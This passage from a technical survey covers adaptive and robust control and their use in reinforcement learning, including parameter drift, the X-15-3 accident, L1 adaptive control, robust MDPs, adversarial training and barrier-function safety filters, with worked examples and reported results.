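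This slow growth is called parameter drift. It happens because the controller keeps increasing its gain in response to an error that no gain can remove. Drift also occurs outside textbook examples. Paredes (2023), in *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*, modified a multicopter's adaptive autopilot to prevent the instability that drift causes, and tested the change in simulation and in flight.

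In an earlier report under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the algorithms could not be used in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In the published version, they warn only that the algorithms are likely to fail if engineers implement them as they appear in the literature, which does not rule out modified versions.

### Persistent excitation and bursting

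One way to counter drift is to keep the plant moving. Let φ be the list of signals that the unknown parameters multiply, which in the first MRAC example are x and r. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every list v of weights whose squares add up to one,

the integral of (v·φ)² over any window of length T is at least α

In words, every weighted combination of the signals must keep carrying energy. A constant command fails this test because the combination x − r is zero once x has settled at r. The error equation then requires only that k and l be wrong by the same amount, so gains that are both five too high track perfectly until the command changes. A sine-wave command passes because x lags behind r, so the two signals differ.

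With persistent excitation and a correct model, the tracking error and the parameter errors both shrink exponentially. Such a loop also remains stable under some modelling error and disturbance, but Rohrs and colleagues caution that the amount it can tolerate may be extremely small. The excitation must also be mostly at low frequencies, because the high frequencies that would count as rich data provoke the instability.

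Excitation conflicts with the purpose of most controllers. Passengers, for example, do not want a vehicle to weave in its lane so that its controller can learn. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this as the dual control problem, in which the best action must both probe the plant and control it cautiously. Many adaptive controllers avoid the conflict by not requiring their parameter estimates to be correct. Vernade and colleagues point out that these controllers still guarantee good tracking without persistent excitation, because they learn only what the task requires.

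Those guarantees hold for the ideal plant. When there is noise, the controller can exhibit bursting, in which long calm periods alternate with short, violent oscillations. During a calm period, the measurements contain little except noise, and the parameters drift in directions that the data do not constrain. Eventually they reach values that make the loop unstable, and the state begins to oscillate. The oscillation provides informative data, so the parameters quickly return to good values and the plant becomes calm again. Estimators that discount old data, as they must if the plant changes over time, are especially prone to bursting because noise gradually replaces the informative data collected while the plant was moving. Bursting is hard to detect in testing because an hour of perfect regulation may be one of the calm periods.

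### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. The third of the three built, the X-15-3, carried Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive flight control system. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

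The MH-96 predated the Lyapunov-based designs and had no proof of stability. It adjusted one gain per axis without estimating the aircraft's constants. The system raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This kept the gain as high as the aircraft could tolerate in both thin and dense air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system gave pilots a nearly constant response in almost all aerodynamic conditions and helped most during re-entry. The same report notes that the gain sometimes rose above the critical value in flight. Mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation then led to diverging motions.

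Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted right in yaw. Adams was using an attitude display in a mode pilots seldom selected, and he probably misread it, while ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. At 10:34:30 the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

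On this account, the accident started with the electrical fault, the display and the failure to abort the flight, before the adaptive gain played a part. After the aircraft had come out of the spin, the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed it. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role in the accident. They simulated the aircraft with its MH-96 adaptive controller and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its flight path near the peak and entered a spin, and the controller's adaptive gain began to oscillate. The simulation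 did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking that preceded the drift in the real flight, or the recovery from the spin. A sudden loss of effectiveness was enough to make the simulated MH-96 lose control of the aircraft, but the 80% figure is an assumption, and other faults might produce a similar path.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combines a conventional optimal controller for ten flight conditions with an adaptive part whose parameters are limited. When a control surface reaches its stop, the design subtracts the resulting part of the tracking error, so the controller does not adapt to an error it cannot correct. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its mission. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. This conclusion goes beyond what the simulation tested, because an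 automatic loop replaced the pilot, which ruled out the possibility of misreading a display.

### Repairs to the update rule

The 1980s produced several modifications that keep the parameters bounded when the plant does not match its model.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough that disturbances alone could cause it. The designer must know how large such errors can be, and adaptation can't reduce the error further once it is below the threshold. In the ripple example, a threshold of 0.12 freezes the gain as long as k is below about 2.8. Above that, feedback amplifies the ripple past the threshold and the drift resumes.

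Projection keeps each parameter inside a fixed range by cancelling any update that would take it outside. With a ceiling of k = 10, the gain in the ripple example still drifts, but only to 10, where the loop is stable and the ripple is about 2.4 times its original size. The designer must know a range that contains the ideal parameters. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps a one-state adaptive loop bounded for any command and for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues extended this in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to linear plants with many states, if the controller can measure all of them.

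Leakage continually pulls the parameters back towards a chosen value, usually zero. It needs no bound on the disturbance, but it weakens the controller even when there is no disturbance. Adding leakage to the vehicle example gives dk/dt = γx² − σk, and the offset settles at √(σa/γ) instead of tending to zero. For a = 2, γ = 10 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.14 metres. The offset persists because the gain decays when the vehicle is near the middle of the lane. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so it fades as tracking improves.

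Normalisation divides the parameter update by a measure of signal size, so that a large transient cannot throw the parameters far off. To handle dynamics that the model leaves out, this measure must grow at least as fast as their effect, so the designer has to know something about how fast those dynamics are. Normalisation also slows adaptation when errors are large, which is when fast adaptation matters most, and it does not prevent parameter drift on its own.

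| Repair | What the designer must know | What the controller gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Largest error that disturbances can cause | Accuracy below the threshold |
| Projection | A range that contains the ideal parameters | Any plant that needs parameters outside it |
| Leakage | A reasonable resting value for the parameters | Zero error, even without disturbances |
| Normalisation | A signal that bounds the effect of neglected dynamics | Speed of adaptation in large transients |
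| L1 adaptive control | Bounds on the unknowns, and a suitable filter | Correction of anything faster than the filter |

Designers usually combine several of these, and the resulting guarantees are narrower than those for the ideal plant. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with neglected dynamics or constraints, the guarantees are typically no longer global and hold only from some starting conditions. A research summary published by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes useful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for linear plants with measurable states. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of noisy nonlinear plants, provided the neglected dynamics stay below a certain threshold relative to the plant's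 signals. A larger neural network may model the plant more closely, but it can also lower this threshold.

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control, from the 2000s, aims to adapt quickly while keeping a predictable tolerance of neglected dynamics. A fast estimator calculates how far the plant departs from its model, and a low-pass filter removes the rapid part of the correction before it reaches the actuator. The estimator can therefore run as fast as the computer allows without exciting the fast dynamics. The method is named after the L1 norm, which appears in its stability condition and measures the largest output that a bounded input can cause. The overview *L1 adaptive control* presents Rohrs's plant as one of its benchmarks and describes several flight tests.

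In 2014 a group of adaptive-control researchers, among them Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and Romeo Ortega, disputed these claims. One objection was that with very fast estimation, little adaptation is left. The argument takes only a few lines for the plant

dx/dt = −c x + u + s

where s stands for everything that the model leaves out. A very fast estimator recovers s almost exactly, as dx/dt + c x − u. A first-order filter of bandwidth ω then produces the action through du/dt = −ω(u + s). Substituting for s gives du/dt = −ω(dx/dt + c x), which integrates to

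u = −ω x − ωc × (the integral of x)

up to a constant. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller with fixed gains, the most common type in industry. No adaptive parameter appears in it.

The algebra is correct, and it also explains the method's main appeal. Near this limit the loop behaves like a fixed linear one, so engineers can calculate how much delay it tolerates, which they cannot do for ordinary MRAC. It is still unclear whether adaptation provides any benefit that a well-tuned fixed controller would not. Successful flights are not enough to settle this unless engineers run the same tests with such a controller.

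NASA's Space Launch System, the Moon rocket that first flew in November 2022, uses a far more modest adaptive controller. An adaptive rule can roughly double or halve the overall gain of a conventional autopilot. The rule raises the gain when the rocket departs from its reference model, lowers it when the control signal starts to oscillate, and otherwise returns it to its design value. The idea is close to that of the MH-96, but with projection and leakage added, and with a fixed controller that normally flies the rocket without adaptive adjustment.

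## How is robust control built into reinforcement learning?

A designer who can bound a plant's uncertainty can use that bound at several points in RL. The algorithm can search for the policy that does best under the worst model within the bound, or it can train the policy against an opponent that produces disturbances. A safety filter can also check each action of an ordinary learned policy and correct the unsafe ones before they reach the plant. These methods differ in what they guarantee and in whether the guarantee holds during learning.

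### Planning for the worst model

The standard model in RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). In its simplest form, it has finitely many states and actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability for each possible next state. A discount factor β < 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value v(s) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve starting from s.

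A robust MDP has a whole set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust return as its expected return under the worst member of this set. If an imagined adversary may choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, the best robust values satisfy

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

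P(s, a) contains the distributions that the designer considers possible after action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimisation added. To solve it, a computer starts from any guess for v and repeatedly replaces that guess with the value of the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β, so with β = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 passes.

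For example, suppose a walking robot has two gaits. The slow gait earns a reward of 1 per step and never falls. The fast gait earns 2 per step but falls with a fixed probability between 2% and 20% on each step, and a fallen robot earns nothing more. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the slow gait is worth 10. The fast gait is worth 16.9 if the probability is 2% and only 7.1 if it is 20%. An algorithm that assumes 2% chooses the fast gait, but the robust equation uses the worst case, 20%, and therefore selects the slow gait.

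The (s, a)-rectangularity condition means that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but jointly for all actions in that state. Efficient algorithms can find near-optimal policies in both cases.

Physical constants do not fit this condition. In the one-step plant of the first section, the same unknown number a acts at every offset x. A rectangular set would allow a different a at each x, and since x almost never repeats exactly, a could then change at almost every step. No controller can handle such changes over the range from 0 to 2.4, as that section noted. Rectangularity simplifies the calculation but makes the result more conservative, because it ignores a regularity that a policy could have learned.

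*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which this regularity is valuable. The system returns to the same starting state on every second step. From there, one action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the designer doesn't know which is which. The best policy without memory chooses at random and has a value of 2.37 when β = 0.9. A policy with memory can try one action and use the resulting reward to choose the better action from then on. Its value is 4.29, close to the 4.74 that would be possible if the designer knew the better action from the start.

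Without rectangularity, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a network in which only one state gives a reward. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities, but its choices are linked across states because the probabilities leading into each state must add up to one, as must those leading out. The worst possible route visits every other state before it returns to the rewarding one. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

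Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even with a finite list of candidate models, where a computer can quickly test a policy on each one. Constrained RL usually expresses safety as limits on expected cost. The paper also proves that when several such limits are combined with rectangular sets, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard.

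The guarantee of a robust MDP covers deployment, as long as the real plant lies within the uncertainty set. It does not cover training on the real machine, because it applies only to the finished policy. It also concerns expected return and does not rule out individual falls. If the fast gait earned 3 per step, its expected return would be 10.7 even in the worst case, so the robust policy would choose it, although the machine might fall on one step in five.

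### Training against an opponent

A robot with continuous joint angles and speeds has too many states for such a table of values, so researchers let a second learning algorithm act as the adversary. Brunke and colleagues describe an early design that, for linear plants, learned the policy that solves the H-infinity game. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) made the approach popular. Its adversary applies forces to a simulated robot and gains whatever reward the robot's policy loses. The two take turns, each learning while the other stays fixed. On five simulated tasks, including a pendulum and several walking or hopping robots, the resulting policies coped better than the baseline with differences between training and test conditions, and also outperformed it when no adversary was present.

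These were experimental results without a proof of stability. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined the method on linear plants with quadratic costs, where exact analysis is possible. One of their examples is

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

The policy chooses u to minimise the sum of x² + u² − 2.07w², and the adversary chooses w to maximise it. The last term penalises the adversary for its disturbance, as in the H-infinity game. With the linear rules u = −Kx and w = −Lx, each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The loop is stable when this factor lies between −1 and 1.

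Training can begin with K = −4.6 and L = 0, which gives a factor of 0.63 and a comfortably stable loop. The adversary then learns while K stays fixed. Its payoff rises with L throughout the stable range, so L grows to about 2.47, where the factor reaches 1 and the loop is no longer stable.

The policy's own learning can also destabilise the plant. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues started from K = −6.6 and updated the adversary 100 times, which brought it to its best response, L = −2.56. They then fixed the adversary and trained the policy. This adversary pushes in proportion to the state, so a larger state increases its penalty, which lowers the objective that the policy minimises. The policy can therefore improve its score by letting the state grow. K drifts towards −2.92, where the loop becomes unstable.

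Zhang and colleagues found a condition on the starting policy and an update schedule that together prevent both failures. The starting policy must keep the undisturbed plant stable, and the H-infinity norm from the disturbance to the cost, scaled by the penalty on the disturbance, must be below one. In the example, this scaled norm is 1.33 for K = −4.6, 0.95 for K = −6.6 and 0.75 for the solution of the game, K = −5.50. Under the schedule, the adversary learns its best response before every policy update instead of once per hundred updates. With small enough steps, the policy provably stays robustly stable at every update and converges to the solution of the game.

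If the first controller fails the condition, an engineer can adjust its gains until the norm drops below one. But without a model, the engineer must estimate the norm from data. Such estimates tend to be too low, as Keivan and colleagues noted, so an unsuitable starting policy could pass the test.

The proof relies on a property of the linear-quadratic game, in which the policy can settle only at the solution. Kitamura and colleagues show that robust MDPs lack this property in general. They study training against a perfect adversary, where an algorithm repeatedly finds the exact worst model for the current policy and improves the policy slightly against it. They show that this algorithm can fail to find a near-optimal policy, contrary to earlier papers' claim that it succeeds for essentially any uncertainty set. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models. Training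 that starts from a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 stays close to that policy indefinitely, although another policy has a cost of only 0.1. Small changes that reduce the cost under one model increase it under the other, so none improves the worst case. The earlier claim does hold for (s, a)-rectangular sets, and whenever each policy has a single worst transition model, provided that training starts from every state with some probability.

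With neural networks, the strength of the adversary is another problem. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a plant is hard to stabilise, learning to disturb it is easier than learning to control it. A strong adversary can then make the final policy less robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) proposes an adversary with a weighted mix of two extreme objectives, so that the training tasks are hard but solvable.

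Under the conditions given by Zhang and colleagues, a linear plant is guaranteed to be stable during both training and deployment. Adversarial training of a neural network on a nonlinear robot normally has no stability guarantee for either phase. Brunke and colleagues place such training at the lowest of their three safety levels, which covers methods that encourage safety but don't ensure it.

Brunke and colleagues put domain randomisation, which has no adversary, at the same level. For each training run, the simulator draws quantities such as mass and friction at random from chosen ranges, and any standard RL algorithm can learn from the results. They cite a quadrotor that learned vision-based flight entirely in simulations with randomised scenes and then avoided collisions better in the real world.

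Domain randomisation improves the average over the sampled models, not the worst case. If the simulator draws the fast gait's falling probability evenly from 2% to 20%, that gait is worth 10.7 on average, so training selects it over the slow gait, which is worth 10. But a particular robot may have a 20% probability of falling with the fast gait, which is then worth only 7.1. The method gives no guarantee for an individual robot, in training or in deployment.

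### Checking each action before it reaches the plant

A safety filter sits between the learned policy and the actuators. It passes safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. To decide which actions are safe, many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Let the plant be

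dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) u

so that the action u enters linearly. Then h is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The condition lets h shrink at a rate of at most αh, where α is a positive constant the engineer chooses. After time t, h is therefore still at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative. The plant may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer.

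By the chain rule, dh/dt equals ∇h · (f + g u), where the gradient ∇h tells how h changes with each part of the state. This expression is linear in u. At each step the filter solves the following problem:

minimise |u − u_learned|² subject to ∇h · (f + g u) ≥ −α h and the actuator's limits

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

The robust form adds an allowance for disturbances. If a disturbance of size at most D adds to dx/dt, it can lower dh/dt by at most |∇h| D, so the constraint becomes

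∇h · (f + g u) − |∇h| D ≥ −α h

The filter accounts for a bound on the model's error in the same way. Brunke and colleagues warn that without this, an error in the estimate of dh/dt can cause the filter to allow an unsafe action.

Consider a robot driving towards a wall. Let h be its distance in metres from the closest position it may occupy, and let the action be its forward speed v. A disturbance, perhaps a slope or a push, can add up to 0.5 m/s towards the wall, so in the worst case dh/dt = −v − 0.5. With a rate of 1 per second, the robust condition is

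v ≤ h − 0.5

At h = 2 m the filter allows speeds up to 1.5 m/s, so it leaves a command of 1.2 m/s unchanged and cuts a command of 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s. At h = 0.5 m the highest permitted speed is zero, so the robot must stop half a metre short of the limit. If a push carries it closer, the filter makes it reverse. At the limit, the reverse speed is 0.5 m/s, which exactly cancels the worst push.

Without the allowance, the condition would be v ≤ h, and a steady push of 0.5 m/s could carry the robot almost half a metre past the limit. When nothing pushes the robot, however, the robust filter needlessly keeps it at least half a metre from the limit. A rate of 2 would halve this distance, but it would also permit 3.5 m/s at a distance of 2 m, which would require much harder braking.

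This kind of filter works during both training and deployment because it checks every action, including the random ones an untrained policy takes. It guarantees safety only if the robot starts inside the safe set, the model and the bound are correct, and the quadratic program always has a solution.

### When the program has no solution

The program fails when no action within the actuator's limits satisfies the constraint. If the robot has no reverse gear, v cannot be negative. Once a push has moved it to h = 0.4 m, the condition requires a speed of at most −0.1 m/s, which the robot cannot produce. A larger margin would only delay the failure, because a robot that cannot reverse cannot resist a steady push.

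Limited brakes can cause the same failure. Suppose the action is the robot's acceleration, and the brakes can slow it by at most 1.2 m/s each second. At h = 2 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot is moving at the highest speed the rule allows. If the worst disturbance acts, h falls by 2 m per second, and the permitted speed falls by 2 m/s each second. The brakes can't slow the robot that quickly, so the program has no solution. Yet with full braking, the robot would come no more than 1.67 m closer and would stay within the limit. The program fails because the barrier function doesn't account for the limits of the brakes. Two constraints can also conflict, as when a wall lies ahead and another vehicle follows close behind.

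One remedy, described by Brunke and colleagues, is a predictive safety filter, which allows a learned action only if a sequence of safe actions can then bring the plant to a terminal safe set. The tube planner from the second section becomes such a filter if it minimises the distance between its action and the learned one instead of its usual objective.

### Filters in the simulations of 2026

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses RL to learn a backup policy as well as the task. The engineer first certifies a small region around an equilibrium where a simple linear controller keeps the plant safe forever. RL then trains the backup policy to bring the plant into this region quickly without leaving the safe set. A state is recoverable if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the region in time. The filter permits only actions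 that keep the plant recoverable. The backup policy's own action always meets this condition, so the filter's quadratic program always has a solution.

The task policy trains with the filter as its final layer, which addresses a weakness of separate filters. Brunke and colleagues note that a policy trained without the filter may keep outputting actions that would violate the constraints, which leads to poor performance.

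Yun and colleagues tested the PS2-RL method on two simulated tasks in which the target path leaves the safe set. A wheeled robot had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre while following a path that swings 2.5 m to each side. A quadrotor had to stay under a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 m. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. The reward penalises deviation from the path, so a small tracking error means a high return.

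| Method | Wheeled robot: unsafe episodes | Wheeled robot: sideways error (m) | Quadrotor: unsafe episodes | Quadrotor: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a low penalty for violations | 98.2% | 0.53 | 52.7% | 1.00 |
| RL with a high penalty for violations | 0% | 1.11 | 0.1% | 1.14 |
| RL with an automatically adjusted penalty | 70.0% | 0.52 | 41.4% | 1.94 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 35.8% | 2.51 | 30.0% | 10.62 |
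| Filter with a conventional barrier function | 0% | 1.75 | 0% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 2.2% | 0.68 | 0% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 0% | 0.97 | 0% | 1.34 |
| PS2-RL with a learned backup | 0% | 0.53 | 0% | 0.59 |

A safe controller cannot have zero sideways error, because even following the path exactly and cutting it off at 1.8 m would give an error of about 0.35 m over a whole cycle. Among the methods without violations, the learned backup came closest to this figure. It could also rescue the quadrotor from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup, so it restricted the task policy less.

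Yun and colleagues also removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, and every episode became unsafe because the policy had learned to rely on the filter. When they instead added the filter only after training, all episodes were safe but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger. The filter takes less than a millisecond per decision.

The proof covers both the training and the deployment of the task policy. It does not cover the training of the backup policy, which learns partly from failures and therefore needs a simulator. The proof gives a hard guarantee, but it assumes that the designer knows the dynamics exactly and that no disturbance acts, so the filter has no margin like the 0.5 m/s allowance in the wall example. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

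*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, an algorithm that is given neither the dynamics nor the safe set. Several neural networks learn to predict the mean and spread of the next state. Another network learns a barrier function from a laser-based sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. A model predictive controller then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, subject to the constraint that the expected barrier value after each step is at least 95% of the value before it. The constraint includes a margin proportional to the predicted spread. This margin serves the same purpose as the allowance for disturbances in a robust filter, but it comes from a learned estimate instead of a stated bound.

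Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS with three simulated robots, each of which had to circle between walls and to reach goals among obstacles. In 1,000 test episodes for each of the six combinations, it had no violations. The results for a car-like robot on the circling task show the trade-off with return:

| Method | Average return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 1,154 | 0% |
| Model-based RL with a learned safety classifier | 1,239 | 10.5% |
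| PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty | 1,262 | 6% |
| Constrained update projection | 1,267 | 14.7% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 266 | 0% |

The same robot reached 98.0% of its goals with PECTS and 77.4% with the next best method. On the circling task, however, the classifier method was as safe as PECTS with the other two robots and earned higher returns (1,275 against 1,195 with one robot, and 1,149 against 1,107 with the other). PECTS and the classifier method trained for 500 episodes, and the other methods for 5,000.

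Early in training, PECTS often finds no action sequence that satisfies its constraint. After five failed searches, it drops the constraint and looks for the actions with the best predicted safety margin. Kaypak and colleagues saw no such failures in the final tests, but because of this fallback, PECTS can't guarantee that its constraint is met during training.

For deployment, the paper derives an upper limit on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. The limit holds if the learned barrier function marks no unsafe state as safe and the safety margin exceeds the model's error. Training encourages both conditions but does not guarantee them. In an example episode, the limit stayed close to zero when computed over 25 steps, but over 40 and 50 steps it rose when the robot came near a wall. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 25 steps cover half a second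 of a 20-second episode. The evidence for safety over a whole episode is therefore statistical. If the 1,000 test episodes on a task were independent, seeing no violations would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of episodes are unsafe.

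## How is adaptive control built into reinforcement learning?

A robust policy stays fixed once training ends, whereas adaptive control can correct for the plant on which the policy is deployed. In one two-layer design, a policy trained with RL sets targets, such as the next angle for each joint. An adaptive controller below it computes the forces needed to reach those targets and adjusts its gains when the plant changes. The policy can stay unchanged as long as its targets still make sense.

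### A running robot that loses friction

Vernade and colleagues tried this on the Half-Cheetah, a benchmark RL task with a simulated running robot that has six motorised joints. They trained a policy for a million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that learns to predict the long-term reward of each action and uses these predictions to improve the policy. The robot could run after about 200,000 steps. They then froze the policy and ran the robot for another million steps, halving the damping in all six joints after the first 200,000, as lubrication might do on a real robot. Performance dropped drastically because the policy still applied torques that suited joints with more friction.

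The gait did not need to change, only the torques. Vernade and colleagues therefore also trained a policy that outputs a target angle r for each joint, and a low-level controller turns the target into an action:

action = k_r r + k_θ θ + k_v v

Here θ is the joint's angle and v is its speed. With the fixed gains k_r = 1, k_θ = −1 and k_v = 0, the controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. This version performed as well as the torque policy before the change, but only slightly better after it.

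To make the low-level controller adaptive, they treated each joint as a separate linear system. Friction adds −d v to the joint's acceleration, and the controller adds k_v v. If damping drops from d to d/2, setting k_v to −d/2 restores the original motion exactly, so the adaptive layer only had to tune k_v. They fitted a linear reference model to 200,000 recorded steps of normal running. With the adaptive layer, the joints returned to their earlier behaviour after the change, and the frozen policy could control the robot again.

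This required three departures from the standard MRAC rule. Vernade and colleagues used a step size of only 10⁻⁷, because the neglected nonlinearity would otherwise have made the loop unstable. They also kept the adapted gain between −0.3 and 0.3. Finally, they reset the model to the robot's measured state at every step and replaced the tracking error with the error of the model's next prediction. Without the resets, the model's state drifted far from the robot's, because a linear model cannot reproduce the impact of feet on the ground, and the difference between the two states became uninformative.

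The last modification removed MRAC's guarantee for linear plants, since the Lyapunov proof depends on how the tracking error evolves from step to step. The only remaining support is an experimental result for one robot and one kind of change, which the adapted gain was well suited to cancel. Vernade and colleagues mention further training of the policy as an alternative but did not compare the two.

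### A two-layer design with a proof

*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* presents a two-layer design that does have a stability proof. While the real plant runs, a computer simulates an undamaged copy of it. The learned policy controls the copy, and the adaptive layer makes the real plant follow the copy. The copy takes the place of the reference model in MRAC, so the reference can be a complicated manoeuvre that an engineer could not easily write down. The proof requires measurements of the whole state and four further assumptions:

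- The policy keeps the state of the simulated copy bounded.
- The nonlinear forces act through the same channels as the actuators, as in the matching condition.
- These forces are a weighted sum of known functions, though the weights may be unknown.
- The actuators may lose strength, but none fails completely or reverses.

The real state then stays bounded from any starting point, and its distance from the copy tends to zero. However, following the copy may not be best for a damaged plant. A drone with a weak propeller might do better with a gentler approach, but the adaptive layer makes it follow the path of a healthy drone. When the actuators reach their limits, the guarantee covers every starting point only if the plant is stable without control. Otherwise, it covers a bounded set of starting states and parameter estimates.

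Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues tested the design on a simulated quadrotor that had ten seconds to land on a moving platform. When they varied its mass, length and inertia by up to 25%, a policy trained with PPO succeeded in 48% of trials. Domain randomisation raised this to 75% and the adaptive layer to 82%. A meta-learning policy, which learns from many variants of a plant how to adjust to a new one, did best with 88%, but it had trained on exactly this range of variants. A sudden loss of thrust in one propeller was new to it, and the order changed:

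| Thrust lost in one propeller | PPO alone | Meta-learning | PPO with adaptive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The proof does not strictly cover these trials, because the adaptive layer used a linearised model of a nonlinear quadrotor and PPO does not guarantee that the policy keeps the copy bounded.

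### Correcting the policy's actions

An adaptive layer can also work with a policy that outputs forces directly. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects each of its actions to make the plant behave like the one the policy trained on. An L1 adaptive controller estimates how far the real plant departs from a model of the training plant, filters that estimate, and subtracts it from the policy's action.

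The method needs a known model in which the action enters linearly. It can cancel only disturbances that act through the same channels as the actuators. In simulation, it kept a quadrotor close to its ideal path when propellers lost up to half their effectiveness or its mass grew two- to fivefold. It helped less against a sideways wind, because a quadrotor's propellers push only along its own axis, so it must tilt before it can resist.

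Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on a real Pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint. The arm had to swing both links upright and balance them under six conditions: with no changes, with a weaker motor, with added weight, with two combinations of these, and with a rubber band pulling on it. The policies came from SAC, SAC with domain randomisation, and PILCO, which learns a statistical model of the plant.

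| Policy | Conditions passed alone | Conditions passed with L1 correction |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| SAC | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| SAC with domain randomisation | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Domain randomisation and the correction therefore complement each other, but they can also interfere. The randomised policy already reacted strongly to errors, and in one test Cheng and colleagues had to slow the filter to prevent large vibrations.

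Their proof covers only the estimator. It shows that the estimation error shrinks as the sampling interval gets shorter, provided that the state and action stay within fixed bounds. A stability proof would have to derive those bounds instead of assuming them. The experiments also leave open the question raised in the dispute over L1 control, because they don't test a fixed PI controller in place of the L1 layer.

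In *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a known model by letting a neural network learn the dynamics during training. L1 control requires a model that is linear in the action, which such a network generally is not. When they forced the network to be linear in the action, it failed to learn the Half-Cheetah's dynamics. They therefore kept the unrestricted network and approximated it with a formula that is linear in the action and accurate near the current action. Whenever the approximation differed from the network by more than a set tolerance, they computed a new one.

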